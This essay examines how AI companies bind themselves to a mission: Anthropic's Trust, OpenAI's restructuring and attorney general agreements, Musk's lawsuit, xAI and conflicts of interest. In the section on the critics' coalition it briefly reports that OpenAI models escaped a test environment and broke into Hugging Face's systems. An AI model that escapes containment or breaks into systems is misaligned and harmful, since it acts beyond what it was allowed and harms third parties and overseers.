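For three years, outsiders had to judge the Trust from summaries. Anthropic published an outline in 2023 but kept the trust agreement private, and the Trust has no duty to make public filings. In the charter, loops also found references to a private voting agreement that might limit whom the Trust can appoint. The Wall Street Journal reported on 22 October 2026 that some terms were still undisclosed, four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly.

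Anthropic has described the arrangement as an experiment that it was "not yet ready to hold … out as an example to emulate", and said it wanted to be able to revise it. That is a good reason to leave room for amendments but not to keep the details secret, since outsiders can't learn from an experiment whose conditions they don't know. The prospectus answered some of the questions, including how trustees get their seats and how the founders' share ends.

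The second complaint is that the Trust was slow to use its power. If Longterm Wiki is right that the last step of the phase-in came in November 2024, the Trust took about 17 more months to put a majority in place. Anthropic's argument for streamlined governance in a company's early years explains why the schedule was gradual, but not why the Trust fell behind it. Perhaps good candidates were hard to find, since a director must know enough to be useful and have few ties to a company that does business with much of the technology industry. Still, Kreps's seat fell vacant when the Trust already had three years of experience.

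Critics also object to the choice of trustees. The original five included Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, and Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND. Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained in October 2026. The other trustees Lichtenberg lists are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

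Shah partly answered this when the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who has since left, became a trustee. Anthropic quoted Shah as saying that the Trust needed leaders who understood AI's growing role in competition between countries. Also, a trustee's main task is to choose directors, which a former central banker may do better than a machine learning researcher. But trustees must also recognise when the directors are getting a technical question badly wrong. The present group would have to rely on advisers for that, and the Trust's right to request resources from Anthropic helps only if those advisers are independent of the company.

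Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that selecting trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He said the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. It could do both, because trustees who share the founders' view of AI will take the mission seriously but may also find it hard to believe that the founders have abandoned it.

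### How an open conflict might go

The Trust has never publicly fought the founders or the board. If the trustees learned that Anthropic was about to release a model that some of its researchers considered too dangerous, they could ask for the test results and then urge the directors to stop the release. Frazier said he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus that such a decision must go to the board, so the directors might first have to assert their authority to make it.

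If the chief executive refused to wait, the four Trust directors could outvote the other three, but only if all four agreed. The four directors who dismissed Altman also needed every vote. But the Trust can replace a director who wavers, which nobody could do at OpenAI. The founders can't remove directors whom the Trust elected, so their 50.1% would not help them in an ordinary vote.

They could also ask employees to join them in overriding the Trust, or leave and take the staff with them. Anthropic also depends on suppliers who own part of it. According to Zinner, Amazon held 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4% after the share sale. None of those shares carry votes, but Microsoft had influence over OpenAI without a seat on its board. The suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses rent on its computing equipment, and about $70.7 billion of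 Anthropic's commitments fall due within a year. Zinner points out that having such rights does not mean a supplier has used them as pressure.

Anthropic has about $117 billion from the sale, so a new board would not need to raise money immediately. It would still need a successor who could persuade the researchers to stay. Trustees who serve part-time and have one vacant seat may not have a candidate ready.

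### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces a board

Foundations have controlled large companies in Denmark for much longer, and one of them recently used its power publicly. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes and weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. Through a holding company, the foundation owns about 28% of the shares but has about 77% of the votes, because many of its shares carry ten votes each.

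Novo Nordisk's shares lost more than half their value in the year after their peak in mid-2024, as Eli Lilly took customers from it. In May 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the Foundation and had run the company for sixteen years, began attending board meetings as an observer.

By the autumn the Foundation wanted a much bigger change to the board than the directors did. The directors, led by Helge Lund, proposed to add some new skills and keep most of the existing members for continuity. The two sides could not agree. On 21 October Novo Nordisk announced that Lund and six other directors would not stand for re-election, which left only one of the eight shareholder-elected directors. Four directors elected by employees also stayed. At a special meeting on 14 November the Foundation used its votes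 to elect its candidates, with Sørensen as chair.

Replacing the directors took 24 days. Those who disagreed left because they knew they would be outvoted, and no staff revolt or legal battle followed. The Foundation had a new chair whom the company's managers already knew, and the company's new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, had been in place since August. OpenAI's directors had neither of these advantages.

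The Novo Nordisk case shows that a foundation with a secure majority of the votes can replace a board quickly. But the Foundation acted as a worried owner. It wanted the company to sell more medicine, as did the other shareholders, and its own wealth and grants depend on the company's success. The case is therefore not evidence of how a foundation would act when the right decision costs shareholders money, which is the situation Anthropic's founders designed the Trust for.

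The Foundation's victory also made its oversight less independent. Sørensen now chairs both the Foundation and the company, so he leads the new board that he should be judging on the Foundation's behalf. Whether he was right about the old directors will depend on how the company does over several years.

### Ben & Jerry's

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's is a better test of a mission that costs money. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, the merger agreement set up an independent board for the brand. The board was primarily responsible for protecting the brand's social mission and integrity, and it chose most of its own members. Unilever controlled finances and operations, and appointed the chief executive after consulting the board.

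Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board had to share one business, so any big moral decision about where or how to sell ice cream was also an operational one. They mostly managed to work together for two decades. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling its products in the occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever said the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, objected that the board had not approved that statement.

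A year later Unilever sold the Israeli business to Avi Zinger, who already made and distributed the ice cream there, and he kept selling it in both places. The independent board sued to stop the sale and accused Unilever of freezing board members' pay. In August 2022 a federal judge in New York refused to block the deal because the board had not shown that it would cause irreparable harm. The two sides settled that December on confidential terms.

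In November 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again, alleging that Unilever had broken their settlement by suppressing the brand's statements about Palestinians and had threatened to dismantle the board. In March 2025 it also alleged that Unilever had decided to remove Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, over the brand's activism and without the consultation that the merger agreement required. Unilever denied breaking the agreement. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder, resigned in September, saying that the independence Unilever had promised was gone.

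Unilever then separated its ice cream business into a new company, Magnum, which took over Ben & Jerry's in December 2025. Magnum said that an audit had found problems at the charitable foundation linked to the brand and that Mittal no longer met the criteria to serve. It introduced new rules for the independent board, including a nine-year limit on membership that forced out Mittal and two other long-serving members. Her supporters saw the removals as a purge, while Magnum presented the rules as ordinary good governance. Nine-year limits are common elsewhere, but this one was harder to defend because the parent had been in court against the people it removed.

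The independent board of Ben & Jerry's had a written mission and could sue, which is more than most critics of a company have. But it could not appoint the chief executive, replace the parent's directors or control the money. Each time it used its authority, Unilever could act first and argue about the contract later. The board made Unilever's decisions public and expensive, and Unilever settled with it once. But the board could not stop ice cream sales in Israeli settlements, and the parent company eventually rewrote the rules for board membership.

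Anthropic's Trust has the power that this board lacked, because the directors it chooses sit at the top of the company and can dismiss the chief executive. But neither body owns a meaningful financial stake, so neither can threaten to sell, withhold money or buy out the other side.

### What research on Danish foundations adds

Two companies are too few to show how foundation control usually turns out. Denmark is the best place to study it because it has hundreds of industrial foundations, which own or control operating businesses, including the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, and colleagues compared foundation-owned companies with others. The foundations kept their companies longer than other owners did, and those companies borrowed less, replaced their managers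 less often and survived longer.

Supporters of foundation ownership usually cite this research's finding that about 60% of foundation-owned companies reach the age of forty, compared with about 10% of others. The gap is too large to ignore, but it probably exaggerates how much foundations help companies survive, because founders tend to give a company to a foundation late in life, when the company is established and they worry about what will happen to it.

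If 4% of all companies fail every year, whoever owns them, about 20% of new companies will reach age 40 (0.96^40). Among companies that were already 25 when a foundation received them, about 54% will reach 40 (0.96^15), even though the foundation did nothing to help. A fair comparison has to measure survival from the same age in both groups and match them on size and profits. Even then, founders who choose a foundation may already have been more cautious managers.

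Lower executive turnover is also hard to interpret. It may mean that patient owners let managers finish what they started, or that nobody pushes out weak ones. If foundations were too lenient, their companies should perform worse. But Thomsen and Caspar Rose found in 2004 that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange did about as well as the rest. Still, Novo Nordisk's former directors kept their seats through most of its decline.

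This research applies only partly to AI companies, because their circumstances differ in several ways. A Danish foundation usually owns a large part of the business, so it loses money when the managers do badly, and it can use its dividends to support the company in a bad year. Anthropic's trustees have neither that incentive nor those funds. A public authority also supervises Danish foundations, and a founder generally cannot take back what he gave. The company and its stockholders can hold Anthropic's Trust to account in court, and a large enough vote can change its powers. Most Danish foundation companies also grew slowly, funded by their own profits, while AI companies raise tens of billions of dollars from outsiders, who gain influence when a company runs short of money.

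The research also measures whether companies survive, which is the wrong test of whether a board serves Anthropic's mission. A brewery that survives for a century and pays for science has done what its founder wanted. Anthropic's mission is the responsible development of AI, and delaying or abandoning a product could serve that mission while making the company less likely to survive.

One Danish finding may apply better to AI companies. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen measured how separate each foundation's leadership was from its company's, for example by whether the same people sat on both boards. Companies with more separation performed better. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that a more distant foundation board judges the company objectively, as an outside owner would, because it doesn't become attached to the managers. This is a correlation,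 and a well-run foundation might choose both distance and good managers.

Judged by its separation from the board, Anthropic's Trust is well designed. None of the four trustees in office in October sat on the company's board, whereas most directors of the OpenAI Foundation also sit on the board of the company it controls. This separation is a disadvantage on technical subjects, because trustees who aren't in the boardroom depend on the directors they elected, and on Anthropic's staff, to tell them that something is wrong.

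## The OpenAI restructuring and who can enforce a mission

The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power over its company than Anthropic's Trust, because it appoints every director rather than four out of seven. It nearly lost that power after OpenAI announced a plan in December 2024 to end the nonprofit's control of its business. OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025 under pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states.

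### From capped profits to ordinary shares

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in December 2015. By 2017 they worried that donations would never cover the cost of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most work. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped what they could earn. OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the subsidiary. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers recounted these changes in a January 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw).

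The nonprofit was to receive any profit above 100 times an investor's original stake, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The subsidiary's operating agreement also put its duty to the mission above "any obligation to generate a profit", as quoted by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigns to keep OpenAI under nonprofit control.

Microsoft had lower caps. It could earn up to $20 billion on its first $1 billion and up to $60 billion on the $10 billion it committed in January 2023. But the second cap was to rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years. Even before OpenAI abolished the caps, the nonprofit was becoming less likely to receive a share of very large profits.

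Altman was considering a restructuring well before the board dismissed him. In February 2022 he shared plans with Microsoft, and one aim was to "[r]emove [the] Nonprofit from formal control". The stated reason was the risk of private benefit, which tax law restricts at charities. The crisis of November 2023 may have made the change more urgent.

Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have kept some shares and run charitable programmes in areas such as health care and education. Fortune (2025) reported that former employees and other charities asked the two attorneys general to block the plan. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, though Altman said it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a normal company. The table below follows the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

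| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Over the whole business | None beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Appoints the directors and has approval rights over safety |
| What directors put first | The mission | At best, a balance of the mission and shareholders' interests | The mission on safety and security, a balance on other matters |
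| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of the equity and all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion of equity | 26% of the equity, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant |
| Special right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No |

When the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the new OpenAI Group, and employees and other investors held 47%, according to OpenAI. The Foundation's warrant entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, or about 17% a year.

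Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, defended this in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) by arguing that the Foundation will have more to spend on its charitable work if the company does well. That is true, and $130 billion is far more than the nonprofit looked likely to get in early 2025. But the arrangement also gives the Foundation a financial reason to want models released quickly. Not For Private Gain singled out the warrant, because it pays only if growth is fast. Under the old structure, the nonprofit gained little from ordinary commercial success, since most of its claim was on profits above the caps.

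### Appointing and removing directors

The Foundation's power over OpenAI Group comes from a special class of shares, Class N. Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Not For Private Gain found in the company's filings that shareholders can remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, although the other shareholders may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

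At the closing percentages, shareholders other than the Foundation held 74% of the stock. They could reach the two thirds needed to remove a director without the Foundation only if holders of about nine tenths of that stock agreed, and Microsoft alone could prevent it. The Foundation would also choose the replacement for any director they removed. Investors are unlikely to take over the board this way, but a director who expects to vote against them on something expensive has a reason to consider the risk of removal.

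### What the attorneys general required

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement between OpenAI and Rob Bonta's office dated 27 October, sets out OpenAI's commitments. A day later, Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings published a similar list in the state Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In return for the commitments, neither attorney general objected to the restructuring.

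The most important condition is that, on safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Suppose a new model might help people make weapons and delaying it for six months would cost $2 billion. Directors of an ordinary PBC would weigh the danger against the $2 billion, but OpenAI's directors must not consider the money.

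For everything else, they go back to balancing. Not For Private Gain regretted that the condition does not explicitly cover lobbying, for instance, where commercial interests can also conflict with the mission. The boundary is also unclear. A cut to the safety research budget could count as a safety decision or a cost decision, and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it distinguishes the two.

Other conditions also protect the Foundation's position. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, create new shares that can vote on directors. It must also give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and technology the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The chair of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of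 a model, cannot sit on the company's board.

The Foundation has to notify Bonta's office at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or an amendment that materially weakens its Class N rights. The 21 days do not start until the notice is complete, and his office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes. Neither state has a veto, but three weeks is enough time to ask a court to intervene. Disputes under the California agreement go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

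These protections have a large gap because the Foundation keeps control only while it holds the Class N shares, and its board may decide to give them up. Bonta would presumably get his 21 days' notice and could sue the directors, arguing that they were betraying the mission they were supposed to protect.

### Two boards with nine members in common

Both states wanted some Foundation directors who had no duty to the company's shareholders. In October 2025 the only one was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, and OpenAI had a year to name a second.

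In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added two members to both boards, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano only to the Foundation's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was later one of the first trustees at Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation said he has joined the safety committee and, like Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but not vote.

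| | October 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation directors | 8 | 11 |
| Company directors | 7 | 9 |
| People on both boards | 7 | 9 |
| Foundation only | Kolter | Kolter and Christiano |

The number of people on both boards rose in the year OpenAI was supposed to be separating the boards, although their share of the Foundation's board fell from 88% to 82%.

This met Delaware's condition, which asked for two Foundation directors who were not on the company's board. Whether it met California's is less clear. That text calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" meant current in October 2025, someone already on both boards should have left the company's board, but if it meant current at the deadline, Christiano counts. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a harsh assessment of OpenAI's first year under the deal, accepts that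 he met the requirement but calls it "the bare minimum".

Kolter and Christiano, the two Foundation directors who don't sit on the company's board, can ask awkward questions but can't win a vote on their own. If all eleven Foundation directors took part, removing a company director would take six votes, so the two would need four of the nine who sit on both boards. Those four would be voting against a colleague who had probably made the disputed decision with them.

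OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". This argument has some weight, because the directors in 2023 complained that they learned about the company too late and relied on its leaders for information. That is less likely to happen to people who attend the company's board meetings. But Kolter is entitled to attend those meetings and receive the same information as the company's directors, without having a vote. OpenAI could have given more Foundation directors the same arrangement.

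The states' other remedy is a mandatory annual course for directors on both boards, covering the duties they owe to each organization. The company's chief compliance officer helps teach it, even though the Foundation is supposed to supervise the company.

### The coalition's criticism

Not For Private Gain was fairly positive about the deal at first. In November 2025 it called the deal "a substantial improvement" on the original plan, but said it was still contrary to the charity's purpose. It regretted the loss of the profit caps and of the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. It warned that the power to dismiss directors would be "effectively meaningless" if people on both boards put the company first.

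By September 2026 the coalition was more worried. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation still had no chief executive. The coalition also quoted Taylor's testimony at Musk's trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Taylor had been asked whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so his answer doesn't prove he had forgotten its job of overseeing the company. The apparent lack of oversight staff is stronger evidence that this job was being neglected, because a committee of part-time directors can't examine a large AI company's safety work by itself, and the agreement entitles the Foundation to ask for help.

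The coalition's most serious charge concerns the condition that directors consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the condition, and Bonta's office has opened an investigation, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The break-in shows that OpenAI's precautions failed, but not that any director weighed money against safety, or even that the directors knew about the earlier warning signs. The condition governs directors' reasons, which outsiders can't check without minutes or testimony.

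Critics disagree even on whether the mission has changed. The *OpenAI Report Card* accuses OpenAI of dropping explicit references to safety from its mission as part of the restructuring, while Not For Private Gain rated the company compliant because it had found no change since the restructuring. Both could be right, because the old subsidiary's operating agreement referred to "safe" AGI, but the deal fixed only the mission stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation as of October 2025.

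OpenAI replies that the states' review strengthened its governance and that appointments like Christiano's strengthen it further. The company had also promised to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. It had not published one by September, and the coalition asked that the first report explain what the safety committee had been told and what staff the committee had.

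Another coalition, Eyes on OpenAI, made up of more than 60 Californian nonprofits, argued that OpenAI should instead hand its charitable assets to an independent organisation, as LAist reported in *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. They wanted OpenAI to follow the example of Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and later gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. An independent foundation would have had fewer conflicts of interest, but it would have had no say over how OpenAI builds its models unless it also received the Class N shares.

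### Who can go to court

Someone who thinks OpenAI has neglected its mission usually can't sue over it. Courts don't want every member of the public to be able to sue a charity, because defending the cases would use up its money. Instead, Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to her office.

Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's supreme court allowed trustees and others with a "special interest" to sue as well, partly because an attorney general cannot watch every charity. Later cases extended this to some donors. In one that Gonzalez Rogers relied on, a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. The university took the money but failed to appoint anyone qualified, and the court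 let the donor sue. But that donor had given the money for a specific purpose. Money given outright for a charity's general purposes creates no trust that the donor can enforce.

Anyone else can ask the attorney general to act, or ask permission to sue in the state's name. Musk and Shivon Zilis, the former OpenAI director, asked Bonta for that permission and he refused in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), a court filing. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on one elected official, who decides both whether the state sues and whether anyone else may sue in its name. He also has many other charities to supervise and an interest in keeping a large employer in California. The agreement records OpenAI's commitment to keep its headquarters there.

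A benefit corporation without a nonprofit parent is even harder to hold to its mission, because an attorney general's power over charities doesn't cover it. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue. When OpenAI restructured, the 2% stake that Delaware requires was worth about $10 billion. If OpenAI goes public, $2 million worth of shares will be enough, so an advocacy group with a rich donor could buy enough to sue. It would still have to overcome the strong protection that Delaware gives to informed and disinterested directors. Shareholders with larger stakes could sue more easily, but few of them would object to the company putting profit ahead of its mission.

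Attorneys general have a stronger position at OpenAI because the Foundation is a charity. They can sue if its directors appoint people who undermine the mission or fail to remove them. They can also enforce the specific promises in the agreements. A breach of those promises, such as a missed deadline or an undisclosed amendment, is much easier to prove than a general neglect of humanity's interests because it is a matter of record.

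### What the verdict in Musk's case left open

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission as a donor. He had given OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and he claimed the gifts were made on condition that it remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly. OpenAI replied that the gifts came with no conditions and that Musk therefore had no charitable trust to enforce.

In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt the restructuring while the case went on. She called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Fortune (2025) reported that she indicated she would be inclined to block the plan if a trust existed. In January 2026 she ruled that Musk, as a donor, had the right to sue, even though much of his money had reached OpenAI through intermediaries. Whether he had attached conditions to his gifts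 was a disputed question of fact, so the case went to trial.

Musk sought a payment from OpenAI and Microsoft to the nonprofit that could have reached $150 billion, according to Michigan Public (2026). He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the for-profit structure.

On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk had three years to sue from the time he knew, or should have known, about the conduct he complained of. He sued in August 2024, so his claims were too late if that time came before August 2021. Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in 2018, and in September 2020 Musk wrote publicly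 that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft".

The jury did not decide whether Musk's donations created a trust or whether OpenAI broke one, the questions that matter most for other charities. It also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business should count against him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. "There's no finding on breach of charitable trust," Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the Daily Journal. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

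The time limit matters to anyone who wants to protect a mission through a lawsuit. OpenAI changed gradually. It created a subsidiary with capped profits, then gave Microsoft a licence, then took larger investments and loosened the caps. A donor who sued in 2019 could have shown little harm, since the nonprofit was still in charge. By the time the harm was obvious to Musk, it was too late to sue, because the jury found he had already known enough for longer than the limit allowed. A time limit is reasonable, because companies and investors need to know when a transaction is safe from challenge. But it suits disputes about a single event better than disputes about a purpose that erodes over several years.

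The jury decided what Musk knew and when he knew it. Its verdict doesn't vindicate the restructuring or prevent the attorneys general from acting. Bonta agreed not to object to the deal based on the facts OpenAI had given him, and he reserved all his other rights.

### How xAI dropped its public benefit status

While Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission, his own AI company, xAI, gave up its legal commitment to one. He had founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation meant to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a public report, according to The Decoder.

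xAI ended the status on 9 May 2024 with a filing at the office of Nevada's secretary of state, and made no announcement. A benefit corporation's status depends on its charter, which its directors and shareholders can amend, so no outsider had to agree.

The filing was public, but hardly anyone noticed it for more than a year. In May 2025 Fortune still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen to be public benefit corporations, and one of Musk's lawyers described it that way in a court filing against OpenAI. CNBC eventually broke the story, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The documents came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, whose staff also helped write Not For Private Gain's 2026 report on OpenAI. According to a Dailymotion summary of CNBC's story, the group accused xAI of using the status for publicity, and xAI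 had never published an impact report.

xAI might have behaved no differently if it had kept the status, since benefit corporations are so hard to sue. But a missing report would at least have been a breach that someone could point to. OpenAI can't drop its mission in the same way, because the company needs the Foundation's written approval and Bonta's office must hear about it three weeks before the Foundation consents. The agreement doesn't require any of them to tell the public.

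## Directors and executives with conflicting interests

OpenAI's agreement with California requires the company's directors to ignore shareholders' profits in decisions about safety. But most of a company's deals are ordinary purchases of things like chips, electricity and data, and a director or executive may own part of the seller.

Suppose an executive owns 2% of her own company and 10% of a supplier, and her company overpays the supplier by $100 million. She loses $2 million on the first holding and gains $10 million on the second, so she comes out $8 million ahead. If she owned no shares in her own company, she would gain the full $10 million. She may sincerely think the supplier is the best one available, but the directors usually rely on her to tell them whether it is. Because of her stake in the supplier, they have to judge the price without their best adviser.

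### Where the usual safeguards break

To manage conflicts of interest, companies mostly rely on disclosure, recusal (stepping aside from a decision) and a vote by directors who have no stake in the deal. Informed approval by those directors makes a deal hard to challenge in Delaware's courts.

Cerebras, a chip maker that supplies OpenAI, described a typical policy in its May 2026 prospectus. The audit committee must approve any deal worth more than $120,000 between the company and a director, senior executive, large shareholder or close relative of any of them. If the committee has a conflict, other independent directors must approve the deal instead. One committee member, Eric Vishria, is a partner at Benchmark, which owned about 9% of Cerebras before it went public. Vishria counts as independent, but he would have a conflict of interest in reviewing a new deal between Cerebras and Benchmark.

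These safeguards can fail even when everyone follows the rules. An executive can disclose that she owns part of a supplier without disclosing how much she stands to make. She can stay out of the vote after proposing the supplier and shaping the terms. The disinterested directors may then rely on a price comparison prepared by people whose careers depend on her.

### Enron's waivers

Enron, a Texas energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, let its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, run businesses that dealt with the company. In 1999 Fastow proposed to run private partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that would buy assets from Enron and help it hedge its investments. Enron's code of conduct barred executives from having a stake in a business that dealt with the company unless Enron's chairman found that the arrangement would do no harm. The board approved exceptions for LJM1 in June 1999, for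 LJM2 that October and for a third partnership a year later.

The directors recognised the danger and approved the arrangement on condition that the chief accounting officer and the chief risk officer reviewed every deal and board committees reviewed the deals once a year. The best account of what followed is the report of an internal investigation led by William Powers, a law school dean who joined Enron's board in October 2001 for that purpose. Another member of his three-person committee, Herbert Winokur, had chaired the board's finance committee during the LJM deals, so he took no part in the findings about the board.

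Powers's committee concluded that the controls were inadequate and that Enron had carried them out badly. Some of the employees who bargained with the partnerships on Enron's behalf reported to Fastow. In the second half of 1999 Enron sold interests in seven assets to the partnerships and later bought back five of them. The partnerships profited each time, even when the asset seemed to have lost value. The board committees' reviews were too brief to catch this.

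The directors also didn't know how much Fastow was earning. According to a Senate subcommittee's 2002 report, Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the compensation committee, asked an Enron official for the outside income of all senior executives rather than naming Fastow, because he didn't want to start gossip. He asked twice, got nothing and dropped the matter. In October 2001, after press reports about the partnerships, he and another director asked Fastow himself, who told them he had made $45 million.

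A lack of expertise doesn't explain this. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired Enron's audit committee, was an accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school. The conflict was disclosed, reviewed and put to a vote, but the directors left the checking to managers and never insisted on seeing the figure that would have shown how strong Fastow's incentive was.

### FTX without a working board

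FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, had hardly any safeguards. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned 90% of Alameda Research, a trading firm that was one of the exchange's customers. John J. Ray III, who had earlier managed what remained of Enron, took over as chief executive to handle the bankruptcy. He told the court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls".

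According to Ray's filing, many companies in the group had never held a board meeting. Alameda had lent $1 billion to Bankman-Fried and $543 million to Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering. Employees requested payments in an online chat, and supervisors approved them with emojis. FTX had secretly exempted Alameda from part of the system that automatically closed customers' losing positions. Ray appointed five independent directors, which he said gave the group appropriate governance for the first time.

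A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023. At FTX, nobody without a stake had the job of asking why his trading firm was lending him $1 billion. A proper board might still not have stopped him, since he also deceived investors and lenders, and Enron's board had not stopped Fastow.

### What Altman owns

OpenAI has directors, an audit committee and a conflicts policy, and nobody has shown that its executives did anything like what Fastow or Bankman-Fried did. It is unclear whether its safeguards work better than Enron's did.

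On 12 May 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of Altman's stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The stakes were worth more than $2 billion in total, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026).

| Company | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 | Business with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Helion (fusion power) | About $1.7 billion | Agreements on possible future electricity purchases |
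| Stripe (payments) | $633 million | Payments |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing drugs) | $258 million | Joint research |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million | More than $20 billion of computing |
| Reddit (social media) | None (over $600 million in March 2024) | $200 million data deal |

Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* reported that Altman holds no OpenAI shares directly, although he admitted in court to an indirect stake through Y Combinator. His stakes in other companies therefore matter more, because he personally loses almost nothing if OpenAI overpays a supplier.

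The size of a contract is a poor guide to how serious a conflict is. Altman owned less than 0.05% of Cerebras, judging by the share price in its autumn 2025 funding round, so a $100 million overpayment to Cerebras would have been worth less than $50,000 to him. He owns roughly a third of Helion, so the same overpayment to Helion would be worth about $33 million to him.

### What his recusals covered

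Altman testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and that he vouched for it as a good deal. He was chairman of Helion at the time. Shivon Zilis, then an OpenAI director, testified that Altman and Brockman had disclosed their interests in Helion and did not vote, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*. She still found the proposal "super out of left field" and a "major bet on a speculative technology".

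OpenAI signed a first agreement with Helion in 2024. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides". GeekWire reported that when Molo asked what that meant, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". By his own account, then, he had raised the idea and recommended it before he stepped aside. All three safeguards were in place, but the directors were still considering a supplier that their chief executive had picked and partly owned.

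In Altman's defence, a board should want to hear about a promising energy source from someone who knows the field, and OpenAI had not bought any power from Helion by the time he testified. But a contract can help a supplier before it delivers anything. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Helion has cited a later agreement letting OpenAI buy up to 50 gigawatts by 2035 in talks with prospective investors.

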